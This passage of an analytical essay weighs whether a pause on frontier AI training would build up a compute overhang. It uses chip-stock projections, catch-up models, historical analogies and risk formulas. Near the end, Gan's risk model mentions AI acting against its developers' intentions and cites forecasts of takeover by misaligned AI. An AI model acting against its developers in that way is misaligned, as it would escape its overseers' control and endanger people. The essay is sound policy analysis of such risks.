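The campaign group PauseAI wants to combine the two. It proposes an international pause on large general models, including any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a way to approve particular training runs. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group also supports "a pause on relevant compute improvements" in response to a warning by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. She points out that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much GPU performance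 after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole improvement at once. PauseAI calls the concern serious but thinks there are strong arguments that the problem is unlikely to arise.

A doubling every 2.5 years is growth of about 1.3-fold a year, and better value for money has contributed only about that much to the growth of leading AI supercomputers. Higher spending supplied the rest, so a freeze on new chip designs would leave most of the growth in place if companies could keep raising their spending on today's designs. PauseAI's phrase could cover purchases as well as chip improvements, but the group doesn't say so explicitly.

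### Letting capacity back in

A government can also control how quickly developers return to training. Officials could lower the AI Futures Project's floors in steps and measure the models after each one. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute has spent a year under the 100% rule. Lowering the customer floor to 95%, then 90%, 80% and 60% would raise the compute available for research to 5, 10, 20 and then 40 units. If the developer had 400 units by then, the first step alone would free 20, so it would be safer to set the steps in H100 equivalents than in percentages.

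For this to work, auditors would have to stay on after the pause, and the government would have to resist pressure to skip steps. MIRI and PauseAI care more about when restrictions should end than how fast they are lifted. PauseAI would wait until developers can build provably safe AI. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development.

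| Option | Does the stock grow? | Do the chips earn money? | What must inspectors observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave chips idle | Yes, unless deliveries also stop | No | Whether the chips are off |
| 100% external inference | Yes | Yes, if enough customers will pay | Whether all work is for real outside customers |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | Yes | Mostly | Compute shares, published safety research, model capabilities |
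| Nine-month lag | Yes | Yes | Which models do AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | Yes | Yes, within the risk limit | Models, safeguards and research plans inside each company |
| MIRI's agreement | Yes, in monitored sites | Yes, mainly from existing models | Every group above 16 H100 equivalents, training runs, research |
| Plan A | Yes, with permits | Yes | Chip locations, all training, working kill switches |
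| Cap on total compute | No | Yes | Deliveries, construction and replacements |
| PauseAI's pause with a hardware freeze | Yes, if purchases of current designs continue | Yes, from permitted models | Large training runs, chip sales and new designs |
| Staged release after a pause | Yes, unless a cap remains | Yes, with a growing share used for research | Compute shares and model capabilities at each step |

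## How does a pause create a compute overhang, and how large could it be?

Under most of the proposed pauses, the stock of AI chips could keep growing while developers trained no larger models, and developers could then use the extra hardware all at once when the pause ended. At the recent growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute would be about 2.5 times larger after a one-year pause and 16 times larger after three years. Both figures assume companies would keep buying more chips each year during the pause. Critics of the overhang objection doubt this, but the chips already in data centers would remain even if purchases slowed.

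### From Bostrom to Belrose

The idea of an overhang is older than the proposals to pause AI. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that computing power kept doubling while nobody could work out the software for human-like intelligence. Once someone did, there would be a "computing overhang", a huge amount of cheap computing power ready to run the new AIs, and copies of them might soon outnumber humans.

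Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from the same year, treats this as a reason to worry about hardware progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the book's chapter 14, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress would leave a larger overhang, so AI would improve faster once it reached human level and people would have less time to respond. He also thought faster progress would give small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, a better chance of competing. He concluded that more hardware was probably bad on balance.

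Another of the group's summaries, *Superintelligence 6*, reports Bostrom's view that an AI project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A commenter replies that if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already be using a lot of it, so there should be little left to exploit. This reply is good as long as developers can use whatever they can afford, but it is much weaker during a pause, because the law would stop them from using hardware they already had.

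In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest path was for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve gradually. He thought an early arrival made gradual improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage.

Readers of the post disagreed about what Altman meant. One pointed out that developers could still use much more compute, so an AI that arrived soon would have plenty of spare compute to expand into. Another took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, chips would have improved so much that the AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Developers have room to scale up today whether or not anyone pauses, so a pause adds to the overhang only the hardware that accumulates while it lasts.

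In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If chip production continued as before, that limit would create an overhang.

*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that Altman later sought a large expansion of the chip supply. A later note on the post adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This buildout weakens Altman's argument, though his inconsistency doesn't make it wrong. He was arguing for moving early, before much hardware had accumulated, and it is too late for that now.

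Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) turned the overhang into an objection to pausing. Belrose thinks people make AI safe mainly by testing it, noticing problems and correcting them, and that a sudden jump in capability would leave too little time to do so. She expected a pause to cause such a jump because most proposals restricted software and left hardware research alone. Governments would find hardware research harder to stop, since GPUs have so many other uses. She extended the 2.5-year doubling in GPU performance per dollar to long pauses like this:

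Ten years: 2^(10/2.5) = 2^4 = 16

Twenty years: 2^(20/2.5) = 2^8 = 256

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from the same online debate, also warns that capabilities could jump almost overnight once a pause ends, and that the jump would probably be larger after a longer pause.

Belrose accepts that lifting the pause gradually would help, but says it could not fully solve the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. If a pause lasted three years and the government then let developers catch up over the next three, they would go through six years of hardware growth in three, twice the normal speed. If the catch-up took six years, they would go through nine years of growth in six, 1.5 times the normal speed.

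A government could also keep developers from catching up by raising the limit on training at the ordinary rate and leaving the accumulated hardware in other uses indefinitely. Developers would press for a faster increase, and Belrose doubts that governments would follow a careful schedule. She expects the end of a pause to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

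### Six sources of an overhang

Belrose's calculation covers only the falling price of computation. The other sources of overhang are chips already installed, chips on order, chips made during the pause, money developers save, and better algorithms they haven't yet used in a large training run.

Installed chips can add to the overhang because developers normally use only a small part of their fleets for final training runs, about 5% in OpenAI's case. The rest is a reserve that grows as more chips are installed.

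Chip orders are hard to stop during a pause. Companies plan data centers years ahead, as Microsoft has in Wisconsin, and a buyer that has signed a contract may have to take delivery even if it can no longer train models. The chips already in data centers don't cause these orders, though the same boom produced both.

The number of chips made during the pause depends on demand, which a large installed base could raise or lower. Revenue from customers who use the existing chips helps pay for more, but a company with thousands of idle chips has little reason to order any.

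Cheaper chips help a developer only when it buys them. If the industry already has an enormous stock of chips, it must buy a great many more to increase the total much, so cheaper chips become a less important source of overhang.

Money saved during a pause has a similar effect. A developer that rents compute by the hour could stop training, save what it would have spent, and pay for one very large run later. A developer that has bought its chips or signed a long lease has to keep paying during the pause, so it saves much less.

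Algorithmic progress can continue even while training large models is banned. At the low estimate of threefold a year, three years of progress would make a given amount of compute 27 times as effective. If the rules allow small experiments, a large stock of existing data centers lets researchers run more of them to look for better methods.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* groups the sources into investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It multiplies the three together by adding their logarithms, so a tenfold gain in any one has the same effect as a tenfold gain in another. In the model, pausing software research leaves more unused software gains for later, and AI then improves faster once it can do most research itself. Its author chose several of the inputs arbitrarily and warns that the model may be wrong in important ways.

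The model treats the room for more investment as fixed. According to a useful correction in a comment on the model, that room doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. On this view, the relevant measure is the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run, and the total stock of chips sets the limit. That stock has lately grown faster than the comment assumes.

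These sources overlap. The stock of chips, measured in H100 equivalents, grows both because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. Multiplying that growth by Belrose's factor of 16 therefore counts the improvement in chips twice.

### How fast the stock would grow

If the stock doubles every *d* months, a pause of *t* months multiplies it by:

2^(t/d)

The world's stock of AI compute has recently doubled about every nine months, and OpenAI's fleet about every six. Doubling every twelve months would be a moderate slowdown for the industry. During a one-year pause, the world's stock would grow by a factor of 4 if it doubled every six months, or 2 if it doubled every twelve. During a three-year pause, it would grow by a factor of 64 or 8, respectively.

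With Belrose's doubling time of 2.5 years, the overhang would be only a factor of 1.3 after a one-year pause and 2.3 after a three-year pause. Her factors of 16 and 256 are larger because she assumes very long pauses.

OpenAI would find it hard to keep doubling its compute every six months for three years. Its 1.74 million H100 equivalents would grow 64-fold to about 111 million, while the world's total would grow 16-fold, from 16 million to 256 million. OpenAI's share of the total would have to rise from 11% to 43%. One company can outgrow the industry for a while, but for the whole industry to match that rate, it would have to build chips much faster than it does now.

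The formula also assumes that deliveries keep growing during the pause. The next table adds two cases. In one, companies receive as much compute each year as in the year before the pause. In the other, production stops completely. Both assume that chips last four years and that the stock before the pause came from steady growth at the stated rate. Every figure is a multiple of the stock on the day the pause begins.

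| Length of pause | Doubling time before the pause | Deliveries keep growing | Deliveries stay level | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 4 | 1.7 | 0.99 |
| 1 year | 9 months | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 12 months | 2 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 3 years | 6 months | 64 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 years | 9 months | 16 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 years | 12 months | 8 | 2.1 | 0.53 |

The column for growing deliveries also gives the stock that would exist without a pause. In that case a pause adds no chips and only changes when developers can train on them. Suppose the largest run always uses the same fraction of the world's chips, and the stock doubles every nine months. Without a pause, the largest run would be 2.5 times its original size after one year, 6.3 times after two and 16 times after three. With a three-year pause, it would stay at its original size until the pause ended and could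 then become 16 times larger in a single step.

If production stops, the stock after one year would be between a quarter and a half of what it would have been without a pause. After three years, it would be about 1/15 of the no-pause level at the twelve-month rate, 1/26 at the nine-month rate and 1/85 at the six-month rate.

A smaller share of the chips wears out during a pause if growth has been fast, because more of them are new when the pause begins. At the six-month rate, 25% of the stock would wear out in three years, compared with 47% at the twelve-month rate.

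### Would companies keep buying chips?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in 2023 and posted later, argues that a pause would slow most of the things that produce an overhang. Developers improve their models with better chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as teams of experts and software for managing large training runs. All of these depend partly on demand from AI developers. If developers couldn't train larger models, chip companies would have less reason to design new chips or invest in factories, investors would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field.

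Some of this work also has to happen in order. A company can't test a new factory before building it, and engineers learn to manage a very large training run partly by managing slightly smaller ones. The essay argues that developers might therefore need nearly as long to use up much of an overhang after a pause as they would have needed to make the same progress without the pause.

The essay acknowledges that a sharp jump would be more likely if a pause held back only one of these inputs while the others continued as before. But it argues that because a pause directly delays dangerous AI, anyone who thinks a side effect outweighs that delay should have to show it.

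The most detailed objection in the comments supposes that Nvidia releases three new generations of chips during a three-year pause. The commenter says that one earlier generation of gaming cards was four times better at inference than the one before. Three such steps would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute for the same money. If algorithms also became 64 times more efficient, a training run of the same cost would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 times as much effective compute. If companies also doubled their budgets for the largest runs every year, the multiple would be eight times higher, or about 32,000.

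The commenter's estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes that price-performance improves 64-fold in three years, while Belrose's long-run trend gives only a 2.3-fold improvement. Chips and spending together increase compute 512-fold in the estimate, but the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which would be 125-fold over three years. The assumption that algorithms improve 64-fold is more reasonable, since that is fourfold a year and within the range of published estimates. But it requires research to continue, which some pauses would forbid.

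The essay's author also objected that the commenter assumes chip companies and developers would carry on as before, and questioned whether developers would keep raising their budgets through a ten-year pause. Commenters answered that frontier training is only part of the demand for chips. People would keep using existing models, robotics companies would want more hardware, and Nvidia also sells chips for video games. Existing commitments might delay any cut in chip research by a few years. A reader of AI Impacts argues that compute may be the main bottleneck for AI and will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

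The figures on current use partly support the commenters. The five largest frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. If each devotes half of its share to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, halting that research would free less than a quarter of the world's total. Moving the freed chips to customers would increase the compute available for other uses by about a third at most. If demand for those uses is growing 2.5-fold a year, it would absorb the extra chips in about four months.

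However, current use may not predict future orders well. Companies are building data centers partly because they expect better models that will attract more customers. If they no longer expected those models, they might cut their orders by much more than a quarter. A short pause with a fixed end date would probably reduce orders less than an open-ended one, since a company might still want its new data center ready when training resumed.

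The type of pause matters even more, because companies have a reason to keep buying chips if they can still sell inference, but little reason if the chips must sit idle. The less a pause costs the industry, the more hardware is likely to accumulate during it. One commenter guessed that a pause on only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. The commenter reasoned, soundly, that demand for chips and research into algorithms would hardly change.

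### What the chips already installed could do

Lower demand can stop companies from building new chips, but it doesn't remove the chips already in data centers, nearly all of which would still work a year later. The argument about new chip generations doesn't apply to these chips either, because releasing a better chip doesn't improve the ones already installed.

The developer with 100 units of compute could come out of a pause and put its 50 research units into one run, ten times as many as it used before. Suppose its total compute changes as the world's stock does in the nine-month rows of the earlier table. The possible size of that run, compared with its last run before the pause, is then:

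| What happens | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, training compute follows its recent trend | 5 | 125 |
| Pause, deliveries keep growing | 25 | 160 |
| Pause, deliveries stay level | 16 | 25 |
| Pause, production stops | 10 | 6 |

After a one-year pause, the developer could do a training run twice as large as the trend implies, even if nobody had made any new chips during the pause. After three years without new chips, its largest run would be only about a twentieth of the size the trend implies. The argument that a pause would limit the overhang by reducing demand for chips is therefore strong for a long pause but weak for a short one, because most of the possible jump after a short pause comes from chips the developer already has.

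This tenfold reserve exists even without a pause, however. The developer could do the same run today, but it values its experiments more. A pause might change that choice, because the experiments would already have stopped and competitors would be free to start large runs the day the pause ended. But the developer might want to rebuild its research program before starting a large run.

The figures for the pause are also upper limits, because a company could not easily combine chips at distant sites. The trend without a pause is uncertain too.

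To keep the overhang small after a pause of several years, a government would have to limit chip deliveries or choose a pause so costly that companies stop ordering chips. Limiting deliveries would achieve much less during a pause of about a year. The size of the jump after the pause would then depend mainly on how quickly the government let developers move their existing chips back into training.

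## How fast could developers turn extra compute into more capable AI?

A developer coming out of a one-year pause could probably make up much of the lost progress within a year, because its chips would be ready and a large training run takes only a few months. After a three-year pause, it would have more progress to make up, and some of the steps have to happen in order. Nobody has paused frontier AI for that long, so these estimates come from models of AI research and from analogies with other technologies.

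### Old rate or catch-up?

*Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In one, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate. He thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle" but doesn't know where. The answer also determines whether a leading developer that pauses alone can recover its lead.

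One way to approach the question is to ask how good a model someone could have trained in 2018 with enough chips for a training run the size of GPT-4's. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, chips were the main thing developers lacked. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the methods, data and experience gained in the years between, and a stock of chips is less useful than it seems.

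Stein-Perlman writes that the restriction could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress alarmed the government into repealing it. Developers could also evade it, which gets easier as the world's stock of chips grows, because a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of them. He advises governments to plan a limit's replacement, perhaps a ceiling that rises gradually, before they impose the limit.

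Stein-Perlman's third consideration is that AI progress leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and data, and help with research. A pause would interrupt this, so he thinks full catch-up is less realistic than it first appears. The interruption would be smaller if developers could keep serving customers, because they would keep much of their revenue. His last consideration, how much harm a delayed but rapid advance would do, matters only if developers can catch up quickly.

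### What a larger run needs besides chips

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how much work a larger run can involve. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from OpenAI staff, describes an attempt to increase scale by another factor of ten. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers trained across several. Before the expensive run, they did "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are tests at intermediate scale meant to expose problems.

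The run still had problems. Early on, the engineers' tracker showed about two years to completion, and the estimate fell as they fixed faults. One crash happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a bug in a routine for adding numbers that produced wrong results without a visible error. A short test on a few chips could easily miss faults like these.

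OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two years after GPT-4. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that its capabilities already lagged behind competitors' models. Two years overestimates the time needed to turn extra compute into a more capable model, because OpenAI was also acquiring hardware during that period. Still, OpenAI didn't produce a clearly leading model with ten times the compute.

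Developers can also run short of data. OpenAI's staff said that compute had been the main limit through GPT-4, but that data had become the limit for some aspects of GPT-4.5. The shortage is different for post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Much post-training now uses training environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks, such as repairing a piece of software. People have to design these tasks, and a larger model needs more time and compute to work through them.

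Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time to scale up new post-training methods. These methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. Using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have required more experiments and more data, and competitors were close behind. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose by about 80% in 2025, to a projected $9 billion.

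Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while companies kept building data centers. Something like a small overhang therefore built up even though no one had paused development. Developers had better uses for the chips than a larger final training run. They might make the same choice after a pause and put much of the extra compute into experiments.

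Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that xAI built Colossus 1 in record time but lost key staff, couldn't make use of the site and handed it to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about xAI's ability to train models there, since it could have preferred to rent the site out. Still, a developer whose researchers left during a pause might not be able to use its own data centers well.

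### Which steps could happen during the pause?

Much of the preparation needs people more than chips. During a pause, staff could collect data, write training environments and improve the software that recovers from chip failures. Epoch AI thinks the supply of environments is one of the limits on the growth of post-training, so a year spent writing them could make the next run much better. Whether this work is legal depends on the type of pause. A cap on training runs would allow it, while MIRI's agreement would forbid this kind of research. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that all compute serve outside customers, staff could write environments but couldn't test them on a model.

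Developers would have to wait to run tests above the legal limit, debug at full scale, do the training run itself and post-train the finished model. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. The computation within a run is also partly sequential, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. *GATE* (2025), a paper presenting an economic model of AI automation, notes that developers can speed up some training calculations by adding chips but not others. Ten times the chips therefore can't always finish the same run in a tenth of the time.

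A careful developer that completed a 100-day run before each threefold increase in size would take about two runs, or 200 days, to scale up tenfold. The 160-fold increase that might be possible after a three-year pause with growing chip deliveries would take five runs, or 500 days. A bolder developer could take tenfold steps, as OpenAI tried to do, or cut the intermediate runs short, but it would be more likely to waste the large run on a fault that a smaller one would have exposed.

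AI systems that do research would shorten some of these steps much more than others. They could write training environments, look for bugs and plan experiments, but they would still have to wait for the chips to do the computation. If preparation takes nine months and the training run takes three, AI that does the preparation ten times faster cuts the total from twelve months to 3.9, which makes the whole process only about three times faster. Better methods could shorten the run as well, though researchers would still have to test them.

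### Could methods pile up too?

Researchers may not need much compute to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 improvements to pre-training (the initial training on a large body of data) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each improvement, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day.

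Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the improvements. A quarter needed almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but engineers needed many chips to test some of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the FLOP used to develop each improvement has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost no computation. If that continues, the median improvement will require 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. MIRI's draft treaty caps a single run at 10^24 FLOP. On this projection, the cap alone would still allow at least half of such research, which helps explain why the draft also bans the research itself.

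Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything developed secretly at companies such as OpenAI, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers with little compute would look for ways to experiment with less. A bigger problem is that the count treats every improvement as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scales.

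Small experiments can miss methods that depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several known improvements on a small model and found that the scale-dependent ones did nothing or made the model slightly worse. A researcher under a tight compute cap might have discarded them. But the transformer's inventors saw its value in small experiments, so researchers under a cap could still find some methods that depend on scale.

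If such methods did accumulate, they could make the end of a pause more abrupt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once their level exceeds that of the available training compute. Suppose algorithms and compute both stand at 10, and capability is their product, 100. Researchers improve the algorithms to 30 during a pause, but capability stays at 100 because compute is still 10. When the pause ends and compute rises to 30, capability jumps ninefold to 900. If the algorithms had worked equally well at every scale of compute, capability would have risen to 300 during the pause and only tripled afterwards.

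### How large would the jump be?

Whitfill and colleagues connect compute to a measure of what AI systems can do. The research organization METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues explain the two trends with a pair of equations:

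growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments bring faster progress, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. When compute grows steadily, algorithms and the time horizon eventually grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving that rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the number of researchers kept rising at its usual rate, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% rather than 50%.

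To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are built with nearly the same methods, so the differences between them should come mostly from compute. The results fit a common straight line on a logarithmic scale fairly well, which gives a γ of about 0.454. Ten times the training compute would then make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). The evidence comes from only two families, and the gains may level off for the largest models.

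If compute growth slows after 2028, as OpenAI expects, the equations predict that models able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For models that complete such tasks 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

The same equations can describe what happens when compute returns. A larger training run raises the time horizon as soon as it finishes. Algorithms that fell behind during the pause then improve unusually fast, because developers have more compute for experiments than they normally would with algorithms at that level. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that closing half of such a gap takes months if compute grows at recent rates. Their equations therefore predict that algorithms will improve faster than before the pause while they catch up. But the equations leave out most of what could prevent this, including lost staff, missing experience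 and the time a training run takes.

The equations also give a rough size for the first jump if the developer with 100 units of compute puts all 50 units of its research compute into one run after the pause. Without a pause, its time horizon would have grown 3.3-fold after one year and 35-fold after three, assuming it doubled every seven months. With a pause, applying γ to the run sizes calculated earlier for this developer gives the following multiples of its time horizon before the pause. "Improving methods" means threefold algorithmic progress each year.

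| Chip deliveries during the pause | 1 year, frozen methods | 1 year, improving methods | 3 years, frozen methods | 3 years, improving methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing | 4.3 | 7.1 | 10 | 45 |
| Stay level | 3.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 19 |
| Stop | 2.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 10 |

After a one-year pause, a developer would recover most of the lost progress with a single training run on existing chips, even if nobody had made new chips or found better methods in the meantime. It would return to its old trend after a three-year pause only if chip deliveries had kept growing and methods had kept improving.

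The figures for one year are high, though, because they assume an unusually large final run, which the developer could also have done without a pause. If it used its usual 5% of compute for the final run, then after a year of growing deliveries its time horizon would be 1.5 times as long with frozen methods, or 2.5 times as long with improving ones, compared with 3.3 times as long without a pause.

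### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits progress, not the supply of researchers. This rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a later period in which AI already automates software engineering and each better model speeds up research. In the model, developers working at full speed take 18 months from that point to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Compute doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

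If developers pause for *p* months at the start, a milestone they would have reached in month *t* arrives in month *T*, where:

2^(T/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(p/12) − 1

After a 12-month pause, developers cover 18 months of progress in about 11 months, so they reach the last milestone around month 23 instead of month 18, making up seven of the 12 months lost. After a 24-month pause, they cover the same progress in six and a half months and reach the last milestone about a year late. The first milestones after either pause are still delayed by its full length.

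This falls between Stein-Perlman's two models, as he expected. But the inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project and Gan's own assumptions. In the model, research also speeds up smoothly as soon as chips become available. Months of debugging, or a 100-day run that nobody could shorten, would matter much more in an 11-month period than in an 18-month one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies similar assumptions to a country six months behind the leader that secretly resumes development during a joint pause. The country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed at the start of the pause, and 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. By then its compute would have grown 16-fold and its research speed fourfold, but its catch-up time would only roughly halve. This is partly because most of its early progress comes from learning from the leader, which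 extra chips don't speed up.

### Overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which a technology followed a steady trend, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then grew quickly back to the trend thanks to better inputs. He examined several hundred graphs from a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress. His short answer is that there are no such cases.

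The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose rapidly for two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that some jet cars advanced the record by the equivalent of 12 to 25 years of earlier progress. The record still didn't quite return to its old trend, and soon stalled again.

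Heninger's other candidates fit less well. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up completely, but a technical problem that needed three simultaneous design changes caused the pause. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that producers came back with much lower costs. He adds that nuclear power advocates hope looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, while naively extending the 1960s trend would imply a millionfold cut.

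Heninger suggests several reasons for the pattern, one of which is that governments seldom repeal a restriction completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Like other critics of the overhang objection, he also expects a ban to drive away investors and talent and to weaken demand for the input. He thinks the talent would return more slowly than the money. He expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

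A reader suggested a comparison with the limits on warships that the major naval powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference after the First World War. The agreement lapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, which gives small carriers less weight, American aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from 7.3 to 61.2. Each carrier was also more useful than before, because aircraft had kept improving while the limits were in force.

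Heninger found that total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for those of the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, which is probably the better explanation. The buildup still shows how quickly a country can expand production when it has the factories and a strong motive, but those carriers had not yet been built when the limits ended.

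Heninger's cases may not settle how fast developers could use extra compute, mainly because the AI chips would already exist. Builders of record-breaking cars waited years for jet engines and had little money to spend on them, whereas an AI developer would have chips in working data centers and billions of dollars of revenue at stake. The AI Impacts reader who thinks compute is probably AI's bottleneck adds that many other technologies are limited instead by research into the technology itself.

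Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is also weaker evidence than its size might suggest. He says many of the graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't report how many of those pauses had an outside cause, and only those resemble an AI pause. His point about regulation applies best to AI, since a government that had paused AI might well keep some limits on training indefinitely, however many chips were available.

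## Could an overhang make a pause more dangerous than no pause?

If developers catch up quickly after a pause, the pause is less useful because it gains less time than its length suggests. But it is harmful only if it leaves people in more danger than if nobody had paused.

In Gan's model of the period after AI automates software engineering, a one-year pause at the start of the period delays its end by only about five months. People would still have about five months more than they would without the pause.

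An overhang would make a pause harmful only if developers moved faster afterwards than they would have without the pause, and the extra speed added enough danger to outweigh everything the pause achieved. Faster development could add danger by, for example, leaving too little time to find and correct faults. Suppose a powerful AI launched today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. After a three-year pause, the chance would be 14.6%, so an overhang would have to add more than 5.4 percentage points for the pause to raise the risk. Bostrom (2026) assumes this kind of steady decline in the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but the formula has no term for an overhang, so it can't show whether one would cancel the gain.

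### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In Gan's model, the speed of progress does affect risk. Gan divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. State hazard is the danger of keeping an AI model of a given strength in use. It builds up every month, because each month gives the AI more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger AI model whose properties are still unknown. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes that other writers call this transition risk.

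monthly danger = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by about 0.69. H is the sum of the monthly dangers, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A danger of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

In this model, a developer that moves twice as fast takes the same steps, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends half as long with each model, so its state hazard halves. Slowing down would therefore increase the risk if safety research achieved nothing. In that case, Gan finds that compute floors that stretched an 18-month period to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

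The same logic can favor a pause even if nobody learns anything from it. If developers stop for a year at the start of the period, they spend that year with the period's weakest model, which adds only 0.028 to H. Their compute quadruples in the meantime, which doubles the speed of their research. They then spend less time with the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from H. Because of the overhang, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

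If nothing is learned during a pause, starting it late raises the risk, because developers would spend the year with a more dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, such a pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8, when the current model's state hazard is about 2% a month, and raises it after that.

These figures depend on guesses, including the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk at full speed. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower overall risk would shrink both effects equally, so the turning point would stay at month 12.8. A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out any danger after AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. If AI remained dangerous after that, hurrying past the earlier models would help much less.

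### What if speed itself is dangerous?

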